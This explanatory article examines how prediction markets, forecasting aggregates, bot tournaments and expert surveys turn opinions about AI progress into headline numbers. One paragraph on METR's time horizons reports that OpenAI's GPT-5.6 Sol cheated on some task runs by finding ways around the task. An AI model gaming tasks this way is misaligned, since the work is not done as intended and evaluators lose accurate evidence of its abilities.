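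This change should make no difference to Kalshi's current monthly contract. No model's lower limit can be above the upper limit of the highest-scoring model, so that model always has an optimistic rank of 1, and Kalshi's first tie-breaker then picks it. The older rule in Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* contract could give a completely different result, because every outcome settles "No" if two models tie under Rank (UB). With LMArena's four-way tie, even a trader who had backed the highest-scoring model would have lost.

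Arena also changes how it counts votes. In May 2026 it began including votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) warned that scores might shift slightly over the following month, which included the end-of-May settlement, as Arena added older votes of this kind. In July it used only votes from 1 July onwards to recalculate Claude Fable 5's scores on four tables, but not on the text table.

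Arena can now score a new model before many people have voted on it. It produces these AutoEval scores by training a separate AI model to predict human votes, which gives a ranking in under an hour. In Arena's tests, this method picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the real gap was over 10 points. The leader on a question's final morning could be ahead by less than that, so the result could depend on whether the rules allow provisional scores.

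A headline can omit the details of how a question settles. In December 2025, Kubinec reported in *Prediction markets*, an article for the newsletter The Deep View, that traders on prediction markets expected Google "to win 2026 AI race". The evidence included Polymarket prices of 74% for Google having the best model at the end of March and 65% at the end of June. Anthropic won both contracts. Each covered one leaderboard at one moment, and neither extended past the middle of the year.

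### Contracts that several companies can win

Kalshi also has a contract on which companies will have a top-ranked model at any point during the year. Under the *TOPAI* terms, the exchange checks Arena at 10 a.m. every day and pays out on a company once its model is alone in first place. Since the lead can change, the contract can pay out on more than one company in the same year.

In March 2026, Octagon AI (2026) collected prices for contracts on whether each company would reach first place that year. OpenAI stood at 61%, xAI at 54% and DeepSeek at 20%, and the twelve open contracts added up to 216%. Unlike prices in a contract with one winner, these can total well over 100% because several companies can reach first place in the same year. The total means that traders expected about 2.2 more companies to do so. Google's and Anthropic's contracts had already settled as "Yes", Anthropic's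 on 7 February, the day after Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 to its text table. Traders therefore expected about four leaders over the year.

OpenAI's 61% was the probability that it would be alone at the top at some point, even for one morning. It wasn't a forecast that OpenAI would finish the year ahead, or that it was more likely to lead than Anthropic. Kalshi's brand contract for 31 December, by contrast, can have only one winner, and in mid-August it had Claude at 66.2% and ChatGPT at 14.5%. An article that cited OpenAI's 61% and 14.5% as signs of collapsing confidence would be comparing two different events.

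### Metaculus's two AGI questions

On Metaculus the gap between headline and criteria is wider. The site has two well-known questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each asks when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced a system that meets a list of requirements. For the "weakly general" question, a single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the text-only type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
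- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

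The "first general AI system" question has a harder list:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to unmask the system;
- assemble a complicated model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent, from ordinary instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
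- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

In both cases the system must be unified enough to discuss what it is doing, for example by explaining its answer to an exam problem. A developer can't meet the criteria by joining four specialised programs together.

In August 2025, the median date for the weaker system was April 2027. By 26 July 2026, after 11 months of rapid progress in AI, it had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028. The median for the harder question was then October 2032.

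Much of that shift could have happened without anyone becoming more pessimistic. In August 2025, the median forecast put the announcement 20 months away. If forecasters had still expected it to be 20 months away in July 2026, the median date would have been March 2028. Only the remaining five months of the delay need another explanation.

People might reasonably think this way if they believed the main obstacle was a lack of interest in running the tests. AI companies have little commercial reason to teach their best model a 1984 video game under a time limit. The Loebner competition hasn't taken place since 2019, though a comparable test would count. If there is the same small chance each month that somebody will complete the list and announce it, the expected wait never gets shorter. A median wait of 20 months implies a chance of about 3.4% a month, and the 25-month wait in July 2026 implies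 2.7%. A slightly lower estimate of anyone's interest would be enough to explain the remaining delay.

The SAT requirement could be an even bigger obstacle. Companies train large models on huge amounts of internet text, where SAT papers are easy to find, so a model could get every question right and still fail because its training data included SAT papers. To meet the requirement, a developer would have to filter its training data and convince others that it had done so. This requirement is years old, so it can't by itself explain a change since 2025. But forecasters may have paid more attention to it as AI systems met the other requirements, because the question can't resolve until a system meets all of them.

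A change in who was forecasting could have had the same effect. About 1,800 people had answered the question by July 2026, and the median can move when newcomers join or a few regular users update their forecasts, even if nobody else changes their mind. Comparing the same people's answers at both dates would show how much this mattered.

Some forecasters may have come to expect slower progress. If that were the main reason the date moved back, their dates for other AI milestones should have moved back too, especially for milestones that companies are eager to reach and announce. The median for this question doesn't show whether the cause was that view or doubts about an Atari test. The requirements and the lack of incentive to test them seem more likely to be the main reason, because they can explain a later date while AI systems were improving.

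### When the yardstick changes

Even a question about a benchmark score can be hard to settle, because the score depends on how the testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. A question on whether any AI would pass 90% that year could have resolved either way, depending on which harness its author had in mind.

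METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR could reasonably count such a run as a failure, because the model didn't do the work as intended, or exclude it, because it is weak evidence of the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a way around the task. METR didn't consider the June figures robust. A forecaster could predict the model's behaviour correctly and still lose because METR counted the cheating runs differently than the forecaster expected.

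Sometimes the questions in the benchmark are wrong. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. The correction reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Suppose someone had asked in 2025 whether an AI would score 90% on that tier. A model would need 45 correct answers on the original set but only 39 on the corrected one. Using the corrected problems makes more sense mathematically, but a trader who bet on the old set could fairly object that the event had changed.

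### Who decides

When the rules leave room for argument, a price also depends on who will interpret them. At Kalshi, an internal team checks the result against the named source, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). The terms for the top-model contract let Kalshi start a review at its sole discretion. This arrangement is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust the company.

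Polymarket settles questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up money as a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, between two hours and two days, the outcome stands. People dispute about 1.5% of proposals. Disputes go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. Holders who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. This penalty gives them a reason to vote as they expect other holders to vote, which may not be the most natural reading of the rules.

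Traders can disagree about what an ordinary word in a contract means, even when millions of dollars are at stake. By early December 2025, they had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's US platform would go "live" before the end of the year. The company had opened it to a small group of testers in November. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed about whether that counted, and the question went to a vote. A contract on the "release" of an AI model has the same problem if the company first gives the model to selected customers. *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026) describes a similar argument over whether the rapper Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl when she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone. About $57 million in trading depended on the answer.

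Naming an official source avoids some arguments but can produce odd results. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website named in the rules didn't show the change until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

Metaculus staff resolve the site's questions and can annul any that no longer work. Their rulings affect forecasters' scores. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question resolves it.

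Kota also tested whether AI systems could settle questions. Three language models received search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed. The best method of combining their answers matched Kalshi's decision 83.4% of the time. Accuracy was above 92% for sport and financial questions but below 67% for questions about companies, although there were only 50 of those. Some errors may have come from poor search results rather than unclear rules. Even so, the models often missed the official answer despite having the rules and information about what had happened.

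### Waiting for mathematicians

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result from an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. It said the results without such a proof could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the computer's check, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

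A question on whether OpenAI would announce a solution could settle the day the company made its claim. If the question requires experts to accept the proof, someone has to decide which experts and how many. If it requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to award its $1 million prize, settling it takes far longer. The institute considers a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

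A contract that required the prize by the end of 2027 would therefore settle "No" even if OpenAI's proof were perfect. Under a looser rule, such as acceptance by a panel of specialists, the price would depend on both the chance that the proof was right and the chance that a correct proof would be accepted in time. If traders put these at 90% and 20%, they would value a "Yes" at 18 cents. A newspaper might then report an 18% chance that AI had solved the problem, although traders put that chance at 90%.

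### What to read before quoting the number

- The exact source, including the table, settings or test set-up, and which version counts if the source changes.
- Whether the outcome refers to a model, a company or a whole list of abilities.
- When the check takes place, and whether the event must be true at that moment or only at some point before it.
- Whether several outcomes can pay, and whether all of them can lose.
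- What happens in a tie.
- Who has to test or confirm the result, whether they have any reason to do so, and whether they can finish before the deadline.
- Who settles a dispute.

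## How forecasting platforms combine forecasts from people and from AI systems

Forecasting platforms have no trading, so they need a formula to combine their users' forecasts into one number. The choice of formula can affect that number as much as a change of opinion. In the worked example below, the same seven forecasts give anything from 17% to 45%, depending on the formula.

### How Metaculus calculates its community prediction

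Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The site's main aggregate, the community prediction, takes no account of how accurate people have been in the past. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates it in four steps:

1. It keeps the latest forecast from each person and leaves out bots. It also leaves out forecasts that users have withdrawn. By default, the site withdraws a forecast automatically if its owner goes 10% of the question's lifetime without updating or confirming it.
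2. It numbers the remaining forecasts from the oldest, which is 1, to the newest.
3. It gives forecast number n a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. It takes the weighted median.

Suppose a question about a model release is open for 100 days and eight people have forecast. One of them said 85% twelve days ago and hasn't come back, so that forecast no longer counts. The other seven are still active:

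| Number | Age | Forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 days | 10% | 2.72 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8 days | 20% | 4.11 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 6 days | 2% | 5.65 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 5 days | 30% | 7.39 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 3 days | 60% | 9.36 | 17.0% |
| 6 | 2 days | 45% | 11.58 | 21.1% |
| 7 | 1 hour | 70% | 14.09 | 25.7% |

The weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of weights, added from the lowest forecast to the highest, passes 50%. The forecasts of 2%, 10%, 20% and 30% together have 36.2% of the weight. The next forecast, 45%, brings the total to 57.3%, so the community prediction is 45%. With equal weights, it would be 30%.

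The weights depend only on the order in which the forecasts arrived. Here the newest of the seven has about five times the weight of the oldest, and that ratio would be the same if all seven had arrived within a minute.

On a popular question, this gives a small minority a lot of influence. If all 1,800 or so forecasts on the "weakly general" AI question were still active, the newest 57 would have half the total weight. The combined forecast can therefore respond quickly to news, but a figure reported as the view of 1,800 forecasters may depend heavily on the few dozen who forecast most recently.

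For dates and other quantities, users enter a whole distribution, which says how likely each part of a range is. Metaculus averages these distributions instead of taking a median of people's best guesses. The date it displays is the point where the averaged distribution reaches 50%. Here is a simplified case with three forecasters and equal weights:

| Chance of the milestone by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
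|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Tom | 30% | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Lena | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 27% | 45% | 58% | 70% |

Maya and Tom both have a median date in 2028, and Lena's is after 2030. The combined median falls in 2029, which matches none of theirs. If Lena became even more doubtful, the combined date would move later, although the middle of the three individual dates would still be in 2028. One person with an unusual view can therefore affect a date more easily than a probability.

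### Other ways to combine the same forecasts

The most familiar method is the mean:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways that combining forecasts can improve accuracy: reducing bias, reducing noise and bringing together more information. Taking the mean is good at reducing noise, because when forecasters have seen the same evidence and differ mostly through random error, their errors partly cancel out. The mean can't remove a bias that all the forecasters share.

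A median also reduces noise, and it gives more protection against jokes and typing errors because it ignores how far outlying forecasts are from the rest. But it discounts well-informed outliers in the same way.

The geometric mean of odds gives confident forecasts more influence. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. To combine the forecasts, multiply everyone's odds together and take the nth root:

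O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is then O / (1 + O). If the person who said 2% in the example had said 0.1%, the unweighted median would stay at 30% and the mean would fall by only 0.3 points, but the geometric mean would fall from 26% to 19%. That drop improves the forecast if the person has seen the lab's launch schedule and makes it worse if they were careless.

A site can also give more weight to people with good records:

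(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This should help when forecasters differ a lot in skill and have long records on similar questions. A forum post, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, concludes that the choice of weights matters much more than the choice between a mean, a median and the other formulas. It favours weighting by recency and track record.

Evidence from Metaculus is less encouraging about weighting forecasters by their track records. Until November 2024, the site calculated a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight and adjust each user's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, barely better than the community prediction's 0.108. Another analysis of the site's data, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, found that a small group of the best past forecasters almost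 always did worse than the whole crowd. These findings don't rule out a benefit from giving skilled forecasters more weight while still counting everyone else.

The last method, extremizing, pushes the aggregate away from 50%. It raises the combined odds to a power a, which is greater than 1:

O^a

These are the results for the seven forecasts:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median weighted by recency (Metaculus) | 45% |
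| Mean | 34% |
| Mean, with triple weight for the people who said 20% and 30% | 31% |
| Median | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a = 1.5 | 17% |

### When extremizing works

Making a group's forecast more confident than the average of its members' forecasts can be right if each member knows something different.

Suppose a milestone starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Each piece raises the odds from 1 to 7/3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the two effects, which gives odds of 49/9, or a probability of 84%. Averaging the two forecasts in any of the usual ways gives 70%, which is too low because each forecaster has allowed for only half of the evidence. Extremizing with a = 2 gives the correct 84%.

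Now suppose both forecasters reached 70% after reading the same blog post. They share one piece of evidence, so 70% is already right, and the same adjustment to 84% makes the group overconfident. If such events happen 70% of the time, forecasting 84% instead of 70% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.210 to about 0.231.

Most real groups fall between these cases. On AI questions, forecasters' information probably overlaps a lot, because many of them follow the same benchmark charts and company announcements. A widely shared essay can change hundreds of forecasts at once, and a high exponent would treat each change as separate evidence.

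Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction when the event starts out unlikely. Suppose a type of milestone happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters find separate evidence that raises their estimates to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they justify a forecast of 36%. Extremizing the 20% forecast by squaring its odds gives 6%, which is lower than the starting point even though all the new evidence was positive. The adjustment should move the forecast away from the usual frequency of such events, which often isn't 50%. On Metaculus, about 70% of yes-or-no questions resolve "No".

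*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* suggests choosing an exponent that would have worked on the same community's past questions. Unless a crowd was perfectly calibrated, some adjustment would have improved its old forecasts, but the error behind that adjustment may have since disappeared. If the crowd's members have noticed that they were too cautious and become bolder, applying the old exponent would correct the same mistake twice.

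### Markets against scored polls

*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), the best-known experimental comparison of prediction markets with polls, shows how much the method of combining forecasts matters. The study used two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, in which more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events. It randomly assigned some participants to a prediction market with an order book, where they were ranked by earnings. The others gave probabilities in "prediction polls", either alone or in teams, and were ranked by Brier score. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

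In both seasons, the market was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers reduced the weight of older forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. Recalibration corrects an aggregate that is consistently too cautious or too bold. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions.

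So the result depended on teamwork and statistical adjustments as well as on whether forecasters bet or answered questions. Metaculus makes only the first of the three adjustments and doesn't assign its users to teams, so the experiment isn't evidence that its community prediction beats a market.

The experiment is also only a rough guide to Polymarket. Real markets rely on people choosing which questions to bet on and how much of their own money to risk. Random assignment removed that choice, though it made the comparison fairer. The analysis also left out the superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in the tournament, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

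Platforms may not need to choose between prediction markets and polls. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. This suggests that the prices did not already reflect everything people knew.

### Copying the crowd

Once the community prediction is visible, a user can copy it in a few seconds and usually earn a good score. Few users could expect to do better with their own research. Metaculus says its community prediction would have ranked in the top 10 on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

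Copying the crowd's forecast needn't be dishonest, because someone who knows little about a question has good reason to trust it. But copying makes that forecast less useful to everyone else. In the seven-forecast example, suppose three newcomers see the 45% and enter it themselves. An eleventh person then finds strong evidence and forecasts 80%. The community prediction stays at 45%, whereas without the three copies it would have risen to 60%. This happens because the copies are more recent than the original forecasts, so the formula gives them more weight.

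To reduce this problem, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens. Early forecasters can't copy the site's number, although they can still look up a market price elsewhere. Copying may also be less common than you would expect from the incentives. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* found little sign of herding among the site's users, though they seem to like forecasting the median. Copying is hard to detect from forecasts alone, since people who read the same news can independently arrive at the same number.

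### ForecastBench and the objections to it

An AI forecaster is usually a language model with a program around it that searches for news, prompts the model to reason about the question and combines several answers. In a test by the blog Astral Codex Ten, one from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A good human forecaster might take weeks, so AI systems can forecast many more questions, but their accuracy is harder to establish.

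ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. According to Epoch AI, its "market" questions come from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, while a program generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and FRED, a database of economic statistics. The benchmark converts Brier scores to a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, and adjusts for question difficulty.

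In early 2026, superforecasters still led ForecastBench's overall ranking, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On market questions, the article lists their score as 0.40 and the nearest AI system's as 0.59, with lower scores being better. These can't be ordinary Brier scores, because always answering 50% would score 0.25. The decimal points are probably misplaced, and the scores should be 0.040 and 0.059. Either way, the AI system's score was nearly 50% higher.

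Good Judgment wrote the article in response to a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster in the survey expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecaster score by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). The institute's summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on AI forecasting. Good Judgment replied that many of those who gave early dates also said the milestone wouldn't mean much.

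The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing the two depends on the difficulty adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. The benchmark also tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one win would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

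Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise these problems, but they are real. Addressing the first requires a test in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Readers can address part of the second by checking the separate score for market questions, where the human lead was large.

### Bots against professional forecasters in 2026

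Metaculus ran such a test from January to April 2026. The bots' tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 entrants, most of them built by outsiders. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, or "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so the comparison with the Pros didn't reward bots that had merely been lucky on the shared ones. It used medians to combine each team's probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, the bot team's score was

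100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
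| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −1.25, the bots would give it 69%. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, so the Pros' lead may have been luck, but the data are also compatible with a real lead of nearly five points.

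Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot, so combining forecasts may have helped the bots more than the Pros. One possible reason is that the Pros could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so they had already shared much of what they knew before Metaculus took the median. Timing may also have helped the bots. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half, so a Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return was using older news.

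People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030.

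Astral Codex Ten concluded that the best people and the best bots were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. It also repeated a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if true, this is weak evidence of better judgment on any particular question. A bot can make money by checking hundreds of markets a week and betting on wrong prices before anyone else notices them, even if it is no more accurate than a careful person.

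### What the tests say about AI questions

None of these results shows how well bots forecast AI milestones. Metaculus's spring tournament included questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. But the main result covers 99 shared questions in 17 subject areas, so if they were spread evenly, only about six would be on AI. With so few, the margin of error would grow from about 4 points to about 15, and even a gap as large as the one in early 2025 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

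Questions about company filings also differ from questions about future AI capabilities. A bot forecasting a filing can search for news and check how long similar companies took, but a new capability may have no comparable past event, and recent progress may be a poor guide.

A bot's instructions could make this worse. Metaculus runs 65 of its own bots with the same prompt, which tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible in a tournament where 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved "No", but it could make all 65 bots underestimate the chance that a fast-improving model will pass a benchmark.

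### Many bots, few models

Adding a forecaster helps most when the newcomer makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose n bots are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two bots' errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this number of fully independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

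If ρ is 0.5, ten bots are worth 1.8 independent forecasters. All 173 bots in the spring tournament would be worth 2.0.

The real correlation may be higher or lower, but the bots' errors probably overlap a lot. In Metaculus's survey of outside bot makers, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 misinterprets a question or lacks information about a recent event, all nine bots could make the same mistake. Bots can also use the same search service and so retrieve the same articles. The maker of nostreambot, which finished 11th, included xAI's Grok partly because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

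In the tournament, a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone. Adding more bots, up to a total of ten, made little difference, and larger teams did worse. Shared errors can explain why the gains stopped, but the decline probably occurred because larger teams had to include lower-ranked bots.

Agreement between AI forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. On the question about colds, FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, which Astral Codex Ten found encouraging. If both systems relied on similar models and read similar articles, the second answer added little information. A human superforecaster's answer of 5–10% was a better check, provided she hadn't used an AI system herself.

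The same problem can affect Metaculus's community prediction, even though it excludes bots by default. A user can ask an AI system for a probability and enter it under their own name. If fifty people do this with the same model, the site will count their entries as fifty human forecasts.

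## How expert panels and researcher surveys arrive at a number

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but the organisers of an expert panel or survey choose whom to invite, so their figures come from people with known professions. The organisers have to decide who qualifies, get those people to reply, and turn hundreds of replies into one number. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel and the AI Impacts survey of researchers do this very differently.

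### Who sits on LEAP

The institute started LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute sought prominent people a government might ask for advice: highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and influential policy specialists. A junior economist had little chance of an invitation, however much she knew about AI. The panel's median therefore summarizes the views of a selected group of well-known people and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what a whole profession thinks.

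Members answer a new survey about once a month. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three and wrote short explanations of their forecasts. Because the institute resurveys the same people, it can check whether a shift in the median comes from members changing their minds, which a Metaculus median doesn't show.

Each wave takes several weeks, though, and the evidence can change in that time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026 and included questions about METR's time horizons. On 8 May, towards the end of the wave, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The median therefore combines answers from members who replied in April with answers from members who replied in mid-May and had different evidence.

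The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Superforecasters are usually much closer to the experts and expect slightly less progress, but they sometimes expect faster progress. For example, they thought an AI system would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant.

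The groups' forecasts may be similar because specialist knowledge adds little to predicting AI progress, or because the groups all rely on the same evidence. In the second case, their agreement is a weaker sign that the forecasts are right, as it is with bots that share a model.

Panellists have little to gain from accuracy, but questions with near deadlines provide some check. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute said it wanted to find the most accurate forecasters and see what they believed about other topics. A panellist who spends the 44 minutes carefully may therefore gain influence, but only later.

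### The "median expert" is a composite

For most quantities, LEAP asks each member for three figures, which the member thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively. The institute then takes the median of members' answers for each figure. On work hours in 2030, the first two medians were 9% and 18%. Murphy and colleagues describe the first as the median expert giving a 75% chance to at least 9%. The 9% and the 18% may come from different people, so there may be no single expert who holds both views.

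The information on the form can also affect the answers. Members saw a starting value of 2% for the share of work hours that AI already assisted. The economists behind that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the value that members saw, but only about four times the revised one. Had members seen 4.1%, they might have forecast 37% if they were thinking in multiples, or still 18% if they were picturing a typical office in 2030.

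Percentages of experts are also easy to confuse with probabilities. On the FrontierMath benchmark, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. That 23% is a share of experts, not the panel's probability of a score that high, because an expert whose middle forecast was 80% could still think 90% quite possible.

### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

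AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites large numbers of published researchers to each survey instead of keeping a fixed panel. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the fourth round.

According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey's organisers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. After they removed responses from people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

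When a survey has a low response rate, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. After the 2023 round, the organisers compared groups and found that most had replied at similar rates. That check is useful, but it doesn't cover researchers who weren't invited.

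The researchers who ran the survey believe it probably underrepresents researchers at the companies building the most advanced models in particular, because these companies now publish less at the six venues, Portfolio reports. If company researchers should make up 20% of the group but are completely missing, and all of them expect a milestone sooner than the typical respondent does, the median of the full group would be at the 37.5th percentile of the people who did answer. That might make the median date a couple of years earlier on a question where opinions are close together, and could make it a decade or more earlier where they are spread over a century.

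The missing researchers might give earlier dates, but this isn't certain. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. That suggests the missing group would give earlier dates, but 25 interviews is a small sample, and LEAP's industry members differed little from everyone else.

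Interviews with volunteers can't show how common a view is among AI lab staff. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are overrepresented.

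The data are also old. Researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. A headline about what AI researchers "now" expect therefore describes what some of them expected in 2024.

### From three answers to one curve

The survey's best-known result is a year by which there is a 50% chance of some milestone. Few respondents gave that year themselves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, goes through the steps that produced it in the 2023 round:

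1. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents are given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years. The other half are given periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and supply the probabilities.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, so that it gives a probability for every year.
3. They average everyone's probabilities for each year.
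4. The headline year is where the averaged curve reaches 50%.

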